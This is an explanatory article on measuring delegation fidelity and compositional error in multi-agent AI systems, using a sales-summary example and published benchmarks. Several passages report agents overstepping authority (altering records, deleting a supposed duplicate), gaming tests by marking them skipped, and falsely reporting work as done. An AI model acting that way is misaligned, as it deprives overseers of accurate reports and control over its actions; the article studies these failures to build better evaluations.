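# Measuring delegation fidelity and compositional error in multi-agent AI systems

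## What is being measured when one AI agent hands work to another?

Delegation fidelity and the compositional error rate are measures for AI systems in which several programs share one job. Delegation fidelity is the degree to which the work done satisfies the task's specification. The compositional error rate is the share of runs that fail even though every part passes its own test on correct inputs. When such a system gives a wrong answer, its operators want to know whether one part is weak or the problem arose between parts that are each good enough, because the two problems call for different repairs.

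### Agents, tools and the messages between them

Most of these programs run on a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. An LLM becomes an agent when engineers connect it to software that acts on what it writes. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of delegation, describes how this works. The model writes a request in a fixed format, naming an operation (such as sending an email or transferring funds) and its parameters. Other software executes the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step. The cycle repeats until the model treats the task as complete or cannot continue.

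A tool is anything an agent can call, such as a database query or a currency converter. Early agents relied only on plain instructions in the prompt, an arrangement that *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls fragile. Developers now declare each tool as a typed schema, which specifies the tool's inputs and their types. A schema can require an amount to be a number without specifying whether it is in euros or dollars.

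The model chooses each call based on the results so far, so two runs of the same task can follow different steps and end differently. Because a single run is weak evidence, evaluators repeat a task many times and report rates.

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, delegates the parts and combines the results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one in the research feature of Claude, the company's family of AI models. A lead agent plans the research and creates subagents, which search in parallel and send back findings for the lead agent to combine. An agent that receives work from an orchestrator may delegate parts of it in turn. Zhu and colleagues mention systems in which the supposed orchestrator does most of the reasoning itself and never produces a plan that anyone could check.

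The delegator is the person or agent that hands over a task, and the receiving agent is the one that carries it out. The specification is everything the delegator requires of the work, including limits on how the receiving agent may do it. The brief is the message that conveys the specification, in full or in part. The report is what the receiving agent tells the delegator about the work afterwards. A handoff is one round trip of work from the delegator to the receiving agent and back.

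It matters to distinguish the brief from the specification and the report from the work because the delegator often has only the report to go on. In the search systems that *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examines, the orchestrator receives only the final response of the agent below it and none of the error messages that agent encountered.

The trace is a fuller record, containing the messages, tool calls and results of one run, but it can still mislead a careless reader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A booking agent may finish by saying that a flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

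### What delegation includes besides splitting a task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. The definition also requires clearly specified roles and boundaries, clear intent, and some mechanism for trust between the parties. Tomašev and colleagues argue that treating delegation as simply splitting a large task into small ones and sending each to a capable agent leaves out most of what matters. They add that delegation normally concerns tasks more complex than those a system subroutine would handle. By that test, giving work to a retrieval agent that can choose among databases and queries is delegation, but calling a currency converter is not. The line is not sharp, since they also allow that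 an agent can delegate to a specialist model with no notable agency of its own.

Under this definition, delegation transfers limited authority, so an evaluator has to measure whether an agent stayed within its authority as well as whether its answer is correct. Tomašev and colleagues want an agent that delegates further to pass on only the permissions the subtask needs, down to read-only access to particular rows of a table. An agent can exceed its authority and still produce a perfect answer, so checking the answer will not reveal the violation. They therefore distinguish monitoring the outcome from monitoring the process, and consider process monitoring essential where the manner of the work matters as much as the result. In a later article for business readers, *How agents can delegate better*, Tomasev and Yadav (2026) apply the rule about permissions to payroll and say that the orchestrator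 should never pass its full set of payroll information to a sub-agent.

The other part is the clear specification, without which there is nothing to compare the work with. On this point the definition describes how agents ought to delegate, and practice falls well short of it. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) criticizes current agent communication protocols for offering no way to state a budget, a deadline or success criteria for delegated work. In many systems, therefore, the only written specification is the ordinary-language brief that the orchestrator composes just before sending it. To check whether that brief was complete, an evaluator must get the specification from another source.

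### A sales summary in dollars

Take a company whose American head office wants a short summary of European sales. An orchestrator delegates the search for the figures to a retrieval agent, which has access to the company's database. The specification contains five requirements:

- The figures cover three named products.
- They cover the third quarter.
- They are in euros.
- They are net of returns, so refunds for goods that customers sent back have come off the total.
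- The retrieval agent uses read-only access, which lets it look at records but not change them.

An analysis agent then adds up the figures and calls a currency tool to convert the total into dollars. A writing agent drafts the summary. These agents and the tool are components, meaning that engineers can test each one separately.

Suppose customers bought goods for €11 million in the quarter and returned goods worth €1 million. The right total is €10 million, or $11 million at a rate of 1.10 dollars to the euro, but the summary gives $12.1 million.

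An end-to-end test marks this run as a failure. If 20 out of 100 runs fail, the operators know that the system's success rate is 80%, but they don't know what to repair, because at least five different faults lead to the same result of $12.1 million.

### Five faults behind the same number

The orchestrator may have written a poor brief. If it leaves out the words "net of returns", the retrieval agent follows the brief and adds up gross sales of €11 million, which convert to $12.1 million. Anthropic had a similar problem with its research system when an early lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

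Even a receiving agent capable enough to notice the gap and ask for what is missing may not get it. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes an agent that handed over work on an article without the article. The receiving agent asked for the text, but the process above it ended without supplying it. The surrounding software can also lose information. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a bug in PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building agents, where the program added the user's message to the chat history too late for the receiving agent to see it. Better instructions to the orchestrator would fix the sales brief but not the PraisonAI bug, for which the developers had to look at their code.

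Alternatively, the brief may have been complete, but the retrieval agent did not follow it. The brief includes the words "net of returns", but the agent queries the column for gross sales. In this case the orchestrator needs no change, but the retrieval agent needs a fix, perhaps a different model or a check on its query before anyone uses the result.

A false report can produce the same total. Suppose the retrieval agent tries to subtract the returns, but its query for them fails, and it sends back the gross €11 million, saying that returns have been subtracted. If it had reported the failure, the orchestrator could have rerun the query or warned the reader of the summary. Comparing reports with the trace would help, as would requiring the receiving agent to pass on any errors it could not resolve. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies delegation failures from the user's side,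 also separates reports that conflict with the facts from failures to follow the expected procedure.

Now suppose every agent works correctly but the currency tool is faulty. It converts €10 million to $12.1 million using an outdated rate of 1.21. This is a component failure, a wrong result from correct inputs, and the engineers have to correct the tool. They should first check that the tool is at fault, because agents also misread or ignore correct results, and *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists both among the faults in its traces.

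The last possibility is that each agent works correctly on its own, but together they convert the money twice. The analysis agent uses the tool properly and passes on 11 million, in dollars. The writing agent's template expects euros, so it treats the 11 million as euros, multiplies by 1.10 and prints $12.1 million in the summary. Testing the agents separately would miss the error, because the analysis agent returns the right dollar total when given the right euro figures, and the writing agent prints the right dollar amount when given a euro total.

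This is an interaction failure, in which the system fails even though every component passes its own test on correct inputs. Replacing either agent with a stronger one may not fix it. The team has to decide which agent converts currencies, or label every amount with its currency. More tests of individual components on correct inputs will not find the problem. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) illustrates this with a robot that works near people. If a requirement omits the assumptions of neighbouring components, some implementations that meet it will break the system, and unit tests that use idealised stand-ins for the neighbours cannot distinguish these implementations from sound ones. A question at the handoff might catch the mistake. *AgentAsk* (2025) describes how a unit mistake, once an agent has stated it fluently, is carried into later work unchecked, and recommends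 asking for the value to be verified first.

### Why the success rate cannot choose between them

In an actual evaluation, evaluators don't know the cause of a low score beforehand, and the most natural guess can be wrong. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) gives an example from tests of security agents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly on a task that required it to reach a certain state and use it later. Checkpoints along the way showed that the model had mostly never reached the state. The final score therefore provided little evidence about reuse, even though the result looked like an inability to reuse the state.

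Anthropic had the same problem with its research system in production. Users complained that agents failed to find obvious information, and the engineers could not tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor sources or failing tools. Adding full tracing let them diagnose the failures. With coding agents, not knowing the cause can waste a lot of time, since a single end-to-end run can take hours. *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) argues that without evidence about components, developers resort to removing parts by intuition to see what changes.

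The success rate can also overstate how faithfully an agent did the work. Suppose the retrieval agent logs in with an account that can alter records, creates a temporary table for its calculations, and delivers the correct €10 million. Head office gets its $11 million figure and the run counts as a success, but the agent has broken the fifth requirement, and next time it might alter something that matters.

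The end-to-end rate is still necessary because it measures what the user gets, and separate component tests cannot replace it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents which each pass their own evaluation can still fail as a system. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of validation methods, concludes that collective failures cannot be inferred from single-agent scores. A chain of imperfect components will usually fail more often than any one of them, so some loss is expected from the components alone. It is difficult to separate that loss from the loss that arises between components.

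### Two questions without a standard answer

Delegation fidelity is meant to measure whether the receiving agent carried out the delegator's specification. The compositional error rate is meant to measure how much of the system's failure cannot be attributed to any single component.

Low delegation fidelity and compositional error can each occur without the other. In the double conversion, the retrieval agent has met all five requirements, so fidelity at that handoff is perfect, but the run still adds to the compositional error rate. With the disobeyed brief, fidelity is low and the failure belongs to one component. The poor brief is harder to score because the retrieval agent's work is faultless when judged against the brief but wrong when judged against the specification. An evaluator has to decide which comparison to use for the score.

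Neither measure is standardised, and even similar names refer to different quantities. "Delegation accuracy" in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) is the percentage of subtasks sent to the correct agent, though the framework's first version defines its multi-agent metrics without yet putting them into operation. *MS-Eval* (2026) scores "delegation appropriateness", meaning whether the main agent delegates when it should and picks the right sub-agents. An orchestrator that sent the sales request to the retrieval agent could get full marks on both, even if the figures that came back were wrong. A published score for delegation quality is therefore of little use without its definition.

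Official standards do not yet fill the gap. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on AI agents in early 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST describes its role as convening experts and analysing gaps to produce voluntary guidelines. In the European Union, the standard for the accuracy and robustness of AI systems, prEN 18229-2, was still a draft in April 2026, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026).

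## What does delegation fidelity mean?

Three publications from 2026 use the phrase "delegation fidelity", each for a different quantity: how often work went to the most suitable agent, how well a planner divided the work, and how far users think an agent kept to what they authorised. None of these directly measures whether the receiving agent satisfied the specification. A benchmark in which AI agents build other agents comes closer, although its measure is simply called "fidelity".

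### Whether to delegate, to whom, and in what pieces

The phrase dates back at least to May 2026, when *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it for a routing score. In the benchmark, an orchestrator has a tool for sending subtasks to other models in a pool of 11 from seven companies. The receiving model sees only its own standing instructions and the brief the orchestrator wrote for it. For each handoff, a rule-based program uses the orchestrator's steps so far to identify the main skill involved, such as numerical computation or information retrieval. The evaluators then rank the available models by how often each passed earlier tasks that needed this skill. "Delegation fidelity@k" is the share of handoffs that went to one of the top k models, with k set to 1 or 3. The score does not account for the contents of the brief or what the receiving model did with it.

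The orchestrators' choice of agent varied a lot with the information they had about the other models. When they were given only the models' names, 14.2% of handoffs went to the top-ranked one. The share was 29.5% when they could look up a profile of each model during the task, and 7.5% when the evaluators put a hand-written description into the prompt beforehand. The quality of the final answers hardly differed between these conditions, and Gao and colleagues conclude that evaluating quality alone would not reveal the differences in routing.

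That is fair, but routing may still matter for quality. In the names-only condition, orchestrators delegated an average of 0.41 times per task on general-assistant questions and only 0.02 times on airline and retail dialogues, so their choices had little chance to affect the results. The rankings can also rest on little data. Claude Opus 4.7's second place for complying with a domain's policies was based on 11 tasks, so one more failure would have lowered its pass rate from 82% to 73%.

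An orchestrator also has to decide whether to delegate at all. *MS-Eval* measures this with 166 workplace tasks. Annotators marked 89 as needing sub-agents and 77 as not needing them. The under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 tasks in which the orchestrator did all the work itself, and the over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 in which it delegated anyway. For example, an orchestrator that handles 20 of the 89 alone and delegates in 7 of the 77 has an under-delegation rate of 22% and an over-delegation rate of 9%.

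The benchmark then compares the handoffs with a reference plan. Suppose the plan contains three pieces of delegated work, and the main agent delegates four, two of which match. Its precision is 2/4, its recall is 2/3, and its F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) is 0.57. The overall index is the F1 score multiplied by the average of three scores that compare success, speed and cost with those of a single agent. Each of these three scores is 50% when the multi-agent system and the single agent do equally well, so perfect matching with no gain over a single agent gives an index of 50%. The best setup without access to the reference plan reached 24.6%.

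A reference plan differs from a specification. The *MS-Eval* annotators wrote their plans to get as much work as possible done in parallel and to keep exploratory searches out of the main agent's context. These are sensible aims, but a user who wants a sales summary may not care about either. An orchestrator that divides the work in another good way loses marks even if it meets every user requirement.

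The same problem affects the second use of the term. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) define delegation fidelity as the share of reference sub-results that a decomposition recovers. Their tasks are small arithmetic problems with two pairs of numbers. The reference solution has three steps, one to calculate each pair and one to combine the results. They ran 20 tasks under each of two policies, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The policy that planned the steps before solving them scored 1.00, and the policy that answered in a single step scored 0.37, although both got every final answer right.

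The gap is statistically solid, but the design nearly guarantees it, because a single-step answer contains little beyond the last of the three results and so should score about one third. Chen and colleagues value the intermediate results because a planner can delegate, check and repair them. But unless the delegator asked for those results, omitting them breaks no requirement. The experiment also stops at the decomposition, so it does not test whether a receiving agent would have carried out its piece as instructed. Chen and colleagues say that their benchmark does not measure whether an agent understood the user's intent.

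### What the user believes and what the user gets

The third use comes from research on how people judge AI services. *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review article in the journal *AI and Society*, proposes Delegated Agency Theory. It defines delegation fidelity as how closely users think the behaviour they experience matches the contract they believe they set, including its goals, constraints, permissions and remedies. The theory holds that users perceive higher fidelity when the contract is clear, the agent suits the task, the controls are visible and there are good ways to recover from mistakes. It also holds that perceived fidelity affects whether users keep relying on the agent, complain or switch to another.

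This definition has an advantage over the routing and decomposition scores because it includes the limits the user placed on the agent. It is also a reasonable measure for a company that wants to predict whether its customers will stay. In the cases that matter most, however, it fails to measure what the agent did. If the retrieval agent falsely says it subtracted returns, head office will be satisfied until someone checks. A user can also forget to state a constraint, believe it was part of the contract, and mark down an agent that never received it.

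Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, measure behaviour instead of impressions. They ask coding agents to build or modify other agents from a written requirement, and then run the delivered agent on cases that its builder never saw. Their formula for the fidelity of a delivered agent is, in simplified notation,

$$F = V \times \mathbb{E}[\mu]$$

V is a validity gate. It is 1 if the delivered agent starts, produces output in a readable format, and was built by changing only what its builder was allowed to change. Otherwise V is 0, and so is the whole score. μ is a grade from 0 to 1 for how well the agent satisfies the requirement in one case, and 𝔼[μ] is the expected grade over all the cases the requirement implies and over repeated runs. A valid agent that earns 0.9 in half the cases and 0.3 in the other half has a fidelity of 0.6. An agent whose builder edited forbidden files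 has a fidelity of 0, however well it works.

An evaluator who tests an agent only on the cases its builders practised on can greatly overestimate its ability. For each new agent, Wang and colleagues gave the builders two example cases to practise on and held back six others. Builds that scored at least 90 out of 100 by the end of practice averaged 9.9 on the held-back cases.

*AgentSWE* rightly measures whether the work satisfies the customer's requirements. But its builders receive the written requirements directly, so no orchestrator can lose part of them. Wang and colleagues also find that builders claim to have completed work when their own records show otherwise, yet the formula doesn't account for whether reports are true. In a multi-agent system, agents can lose part of a requirement or report falsely at every handoff.

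No published proposal seems to pair delegation fidelity with a compositional error rate, either. Chen and colleagues come nearest, reporting delegation fidelity next to a "cascade radius", the number of later stages that a single error corrupts, but this does not measure how often sound components fail together. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief by Nugteren from the Mila AI institute, recommends that the European Commission require interaction-focused testing for high-risk systems, but mentions neither measure. The pairing is therefore best treated as a convenient way to organise the evidence.

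### From specification to brief, work and report

A usable definition of delegation fidelity has to identify where fidelity is lost as well as how much. Loss can occur separately at each of three steps: when the delegator's specification becomes a brief, when the brief becomes work, and when the work becomes a report back to the delegator.

The specification for the sales figures has five requirements: the three named products, the third quarter, euros, net of returns, and read-only access. Suppose the orchestrator's brief leaves out "net of returns" and conveys the other four. The retrieval agent then looks up only two of the three products. It gets the quarter and currency right and uses read-only access, but it adds up gross sales because the brief didn't mention returns. It reports that it met all four requirements in the brief.

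| Link | What the evaluator counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Specification to brief | Requirements that the brief conveys | 4 of 5 = 0.8 |
| Brief to work | Conveyed requirements that the work meets | 3 of 4 = 0.75 |
| Specification to work (end to end) | All requirements that the work meets | 3 of 5 = 0.6 |
| Work to report | Claims in the report that are true | 3 of 4 = 0.75 |

Delegation fidelity, defined as the degree to which the work satisfies the specification, is the end-to-end score of 0.6. This is the product of 0.8 for the orchestrator's brief and 0.75 for the retrieval agent's work, and the two factors help locate what needs fixing. The orchestrator lost one requirement and the retrieval agent lost another. If the brief had been complete and the agent had met only three of the five requirements, the end-to-end score would still be 0.6, but the factors would be 1 and 0.6, and rewriting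 the orchestrator's instructions would not help.

The product is only correct if the agent meets none of the omitted requirements. Suppose that the database's standard sales column happens to be net of returns already. The agent then meets that requirement without knowing about it, and the end-to-end score rises to 4/5 = 0.8 while the product stays at 0.6. The general formula needs a second term. If S is the set of requirements in the specification, B the set that the brief conveys and W the set that the work meets, then

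$$\frac{|W|}{|S|} = \frac{|B|}{|S|} \times \frac{|W \cap B|}{|B|} + \frac{|W \setminus B|}{|S|}$$

The last term is the share of requirements that the agent met even though the brief omitted them. Here it is 1/5, which accounts for the difference. The product alone is too low a score for such a system, but an evaluator who reports only the end-to-end figure may not notice that the system depends on how a database column was set up.

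Scoring the first link takes some judgement, because a brief can be delivered and still omit or misstate what the task requires. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* lists delegation with insufficient information as a recurring failure, and counts the delegation as failed even though the call went through. A brief that says "second quarter" when the task requires the third also fails to convey that requirement, even though it mentions a quarter.

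A false claim in the report does not change the work, so the report's score is left out of the product. The claim does affect what the orchestrator does next, because in systems such as those in *Lost in Delegation* the orchestrator sees only the final response. Evaluators should also count how many requirements a report covers, because otherwise an agent could score perfectly for truthfulness by saying nothing.

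In a longer chain, each handoff needs two comparisons, one with the instructions from the previous step and another with the requirements of the person at the start of the chain. Suppose the retrieval agent passes its four requirements word for word to a database agent. The second brief matches the first, so it also omits "net of returns". *Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, describes a chain from user to operator to agent to online services. It points out that fidelity to the user's original intent depends on the honesty and competence of the intermediary at each step.

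### Weights and hard limits

Even when every requirement counts once, the fidelity score depends on how the evaluator writes the list. If each of the three products is a separate requirement, the specification has seven items instead of five. The retrieval agent met five of the seven (two products, the quarter, the currency and the access rule), so its fidelity rises from 0.6 to 0.71 without any change in its work.

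Explicit weights show how much each requirement counts. Head office might give 0.3 each to the products and the deduction of returns, 0.2 to the quarter, and 0.1 each to the currency and the access rule. The agent then scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4, because it missed the two requirements that head office cares about most. With some other weights it would score higher. Evaluators should therefore fix the list and the weights before the runs and publish them with the results, so that they can't raise a score by changing either one afterwards.

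No choice of weights handles a hard limit properly. A retrieval agent might deliver exactly the right figures but log in with an account that can alter records, and change some of those records. It meets four of the five requirements, so it scores 0.8 with equal weights and 0.9 with head office's weights. The agent that forgot a product but altered nothing scored only 0.6 with equal weights. An average lets an agent make up for a violation by doing well elsewhere, but good results should not excuse exceeding a limit on authority. Raising the weight of the access rule to 0.5 would reduce the problem, but an agent that only logged in correctly would then score 0.5.

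A gate like the one in the *AgentSWE* formula works better. The evaluator multiplies the score by 1 if the agent respected every hard limit and by 0 if it broke any. The agent that changed records then scores 0, while the one that left out a product keeps its 0.6. A stricter evaluator would also remove the access rule from the average, because every run that passes the gate has already met that rule. The agent that left out a product would then have met two of the four remaining requirements and would score 0.5.

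Gates should be few, since they discard information. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) models how much useful work survives each layer of delegation. It treats every misdirected handoff as a total loss but concedes that this is too harsh, because a misdirected sub-agent usually returns something usable. Two products out of three are usable. For some violations, *AgentSWE* also uses something between a weight and a gate, which caps the score without reducing it to zero.

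Averaging scores over many runs can also hide gate failures. If 10 runs out of 100 break a hard limit and score 0, and the other 90 score 0.9, the mean is 0.81. A system that never breaks a limit and always scores 0.81 has the same mean, but most companies would much prefer it. The results should therefore report the violation rate separately.

### Faithful work and right answers

An agent can follow its brief and still produce a wrong result, or depart from its brief and produce a correct one. The table illustrates this with the sales example, in which the correct total is €10 million. Fidelity here means how closely the retrieval agent followed its brief.

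| | Right total | Wrong total |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the brief | The brief is complete, and the agent follows it and returns €10 million. | The brief omits "net of returns", and the agent returns €11 million in gross sales as instructed. |
| Unfaithful to the brief | The brief demands read-only access, but the agent gets its €10 million through an account that can alter records. | The brief is complete, but the agent ignores "net of returns" and returns €11 million. |

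Both runs in the right-hand column score 4/5 against the specification, but when each agent is scored against its own brief, the one with the bad brief gets 4/4 and the other gets 4/5. The specification score alone does not show this difference, which is why *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) favours measuring delegated work against the mandate rather than by task success alone. The paper borrows from principal-agent theory, which studies how to delegate work to a party whose interests may differ from the delegator's and whose actions are only partly visible.

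An agent can be fully faithful to the specification and still return a wrong answer. If the database lacks the last week of refunds, an agent that meets all five requirements can return too high a total. The specification may also be wrong, for instance because head office asked for the third quarter when its meeting was about the second. Both are failures of the system, but the handoff did not cause them.

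The columns of the table hardly apply to some tasks. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, equity and fraud prevention, where no single output is correct. An evaluator can still check whether the agent considered every applicant and kept to its budget. Fidelity is then the more useful measure, provided somebody wrote the requirements down.

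### Literal instructions and intended ones

Briefs often don't fully specify what the delegator wants, which leads to a dispute over whether an agent should do what the brief literally says or what the delegator meant. Suppose two agents receive the brief that omits "net of returns" and otherwise follow it perfectly. The first reports gross sales. The second notices that all the company's earlier summaries use net sales, and subtracts the returns without being told to. On a literal reading, the first agent did its job and the second went beyond its instructions, but head office would much prefer the second.

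Both agents score 1 on the link from brief to work because both did everything the brief asked. End to end, the first scores 0.8 and the second 1.0. The extra 0.2 appears in the last term of the formula, which covers requirements an agent meets without instruction. That term can reflect good judgement as well as luck, and a single run is not enough to tell them apart. Changing the database's standard column and running the task again would help, because only an agent that understood the purpose would still succeed.

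One reason to measure fidelity against intention is that people almost never write down some of their requirements. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, describe trust in delegation as the expectation that a model will execute a task faithfully without introducing errors into documents. Few people who ask for a new paragraph add that the other paragraphs should stay intact. Similarly, in *AgentSWE*, a builder that adds a feature to existing software must preserve what the software already did. A purely literal score would also reward agents that exploit the wording. *Babysitting AI Agents* calls it "deceptive optimization" when an agent achieves apparent success without fulfilling the underlying objective, and treats this as separate from violating an explicit instruction.

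But it is dangerous for an agent to infer its permissions from what the delegator intends. Suppose the retrieval agent finds a refund that somebody entered twice, reasons that head office would want accurate records, and deletes the duplicate. It may well be right about what head office wants, but it has altered financial records without authority, and the next record it deletes may not be a duplicate. An evaluator should therefore read limits on authority literally and requirements for the result by their evident purpose. An agent cannot infer a permission, but it can fill a gap in the brief with its best guess about the result, ideally saying so in its report.

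Delegators also tend to discover what they intended only after the work is done. A manager who dislikes a summary can say that she meant something else, and no agent could score well against a specification that grows after the work is finished. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only clauses stated in the written requirement, including those that the practice cases leave out. Evaluators of ordinary systems can do something similar by writing down the unspoken requirements, such as leaving other records intact, before the first run. If a run reveals an unlisted requirement, it belongs in the specification for the next run and does not change the agent's score for the current one.

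## How do you test whether the receiving agent did what the brief asked?

An evaluator needs to check whether the work meets every requirement that the brief conveys. Evaluators can use executable tests, requirement checklists, reference results, reversible tasks, human reviewers and LLM judges. Each method misses a different kind of unfaithful work, so a careful evaluation uses more than one. The evaluator always judges the work against the brief, even if the brief is incomplete.

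### Briefs that someone can check

Checking is easiest when the delegator writes down beforehand what counts as success. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Sunil Prakash proposes sending a delegation contract with each task, a short block of structured data with fields for the objective, the success criteria, the budget, the deadline and the response to a violation. His example asks for a summary of a quarterly report in at most 300 words, with revenue figures and without speculative projections. It allows 6,000 tokens (the fragments of text a language model processes) and five cents, and sets a maximum delegation depth of two.

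Under a "fail closed" policy, the delegator's software rejects any result that breaks the contract. If the agent breaks the contract by using 8,200 tokens, the software returns a contract violation with the summary attached, and the delegator can still decide to use the summary. Under a "fail open" policy, the software accepts the result and logs the violation.

However, the software only checks the deadline and the budget. The success criteria are ordinary phrases, so no part of the protocol counts the 300 words, and an agent can misreport how many tokens it used. Prakash acknowledges both problems and suggests moving to criteria that a program can verify, such as word counts and required fields. The main benefit of a contract is that it fixes the criteria before anyone has seen the result. The delegator still has to build a check for each one. For the sales brief, the checks might look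 like this:

| Requirement in the brief | Possible check | Error that would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Three named products | The result lists exactly those three product codes | A wrong amount next to a correct code |
| Third quarter | Every sale has a date from July to September | Sales missing from the result |
| Euros | Every amount carries the label EUR | Dollar amounts with the wrong label |
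| Net of returns | A separate program recalculates the total from sales and refunds | A correct total copied from an old summary |
| Read-only access | The database log shows only a read-only login | Changes made through another system |

### Tests, checklists and reference answers

These checks are programs, called executable tests, that inspect the work and return a pass or a fail. The evaluator fills a test database with known sales and refunds and gives the agent the brief. When the agent has finished, the evaluator runs the checks on the figures and the database log, then restores the database and repeats the run.

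Executable tests take few resources to run and give the same result every time, but they only cover what the programmer thought of. An agent can also pass one without doing the work. *Babysitting AI Agents* includes a user's complaint about a coding agent that was supposed to make failing tests pass but marked them to be skipped instead. A retrieval agent could similarly return a figure of €10 million that it found in last year's files. Changing the figures in the test database between runs would expose this. Keeping the tests where the agent can't edit them also helps.

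Some requirements are hard to check with a program, such as an instruction to explain any unusual change in sales. For these, the evaluator can break the brief into yes-or-no questions. A grader answers each one, citing evidence from the work, and the score is the share of yes answers. If two graders disagree, the evaluator can see which questions they answered differently.

Graders using a checklist look at one item at a time, so they can miss errors in how the items combine. Suppose the agent subtracts second-quarter refunds from third-quarter sales. A hurried grader may tick both "third quarter" and "net of returns", although the total is wrong. The list needs another item to check whether the sales and refunds cover the same period.

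Alternatively, the evaluator can prepare a correct result and compare the agent's work with it. This is simple for a single number but difficult for text or tool calls, where many different answers can be equally good. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured how much the comparison method matters. Agents carried out small tasks with simulated file, calendar, messaging and other tools. A rule that required every argument to equal the reference accepted 600 of 1,011 calls (59%), while a program that ignored differences in format accepted 89%.

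Two human reviewers then judged a sample of 200 calls without knowing which model had made them or how the program had scored them. They estimated that 94% and 96% of calls carried out the intended action. Strict matching would therefore have marked two calls in five as wrong, when most of those calls differed only in formatting. Matching too loosely can accept calls that are wrong. Six of the sampled calls did something narrower or safer than the intended action, and both reviewers ruled that none of the six was equivalent to it.

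### Undoing the edit

Someone has to prepare every reference result, which gets expensive for long documents in specialist fields. Laban and colleagues avoid this cost by using tasks that have an exact inverse. One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, and the test works as follows:

1. A model receives the ledger with an instruction to split it into separate files by expense category.
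2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model receives the separate files and an instruction to merge them into one file in date order.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original.

A model that made no mistakes would restore the original ledger, so any difference in content counts as damage. Nobody has to work out what the separate files should have looked like. The comparison program breaks each document into its parts and ignores changes that don't affect the meaning. In a recipe, for example, replacing 200 g of butter with 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but replacing it with 800 g lowers it severely.

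Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, applies this method to 52 professional domains, including Python code, crystallography, accounting and music notation. Each of its 310 work environments has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten reversible edits, and some related documents that the model doesn't need. Laban and colleagues tested 19 models from six companies. Each model made ten round trips per environment, or 20 edits, and any damage carried over into the next round. For six of the models, the table gives the average percentage of the original that the program found intact.

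| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models corrupted about 25% of the content on average by the end, and all 19 models averaged 50%. Performance on short tests was a poor predictor of performance on long ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

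The averages are also misleading because the scores did not decline steadily. Most of the loss came from a few round trips that each lowered the score by at least 10 points, while other rounds went almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such failure in 38% of its runs and GPT 5.4 in 55%. A delegator who finds one early piece of work perfect has therefore learned little about the rest.

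The damage also depended heavily on the type of work. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it keeps at least 98% of the content after 20 edits. In Python, 17 of the 19 models reached this level, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached it in only 11 of the 52 domains. Longer documents were damaged more, with GPT 5.4 ending at 91% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 60% on documents of 10,000. Giving four GPT models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code lowered their scores by an average of 6 points.

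A model that returned the ledger unchanged both times would score 100% on this test. To check whether this was happening, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits by how much of the instruction the model had attempted. Models made no real attempt in only 3.0% of cases, where they left the document unchanged, returned almost nothing or produced unrelated content.

But in 16.7% of cases the models attempted only part of the instruction. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse than a full one, so the scores may overstate how well models follow instructions. Even among round trips that restored at least 98% of the document, 9.5% of the edits were partial.

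The 16.7% is arguably the study's most relevant number for delegation fidelity, because it concerns whether the agent followed the instruction, while the main scores measure how well the document was preserved. It is less certain than those scores because an LLM made the classifications and the sample deliberately included round trips from every level of success. The share in ordinary use could therefore be higher or lower.

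Testing with reversible tasks has two further limits. A low score doesn't show whether the damage happened in the edit or in its reversal, and many tasks can't be reversed. For example, nobody can rebuild the individual sales from the retrieval agent's sales total.

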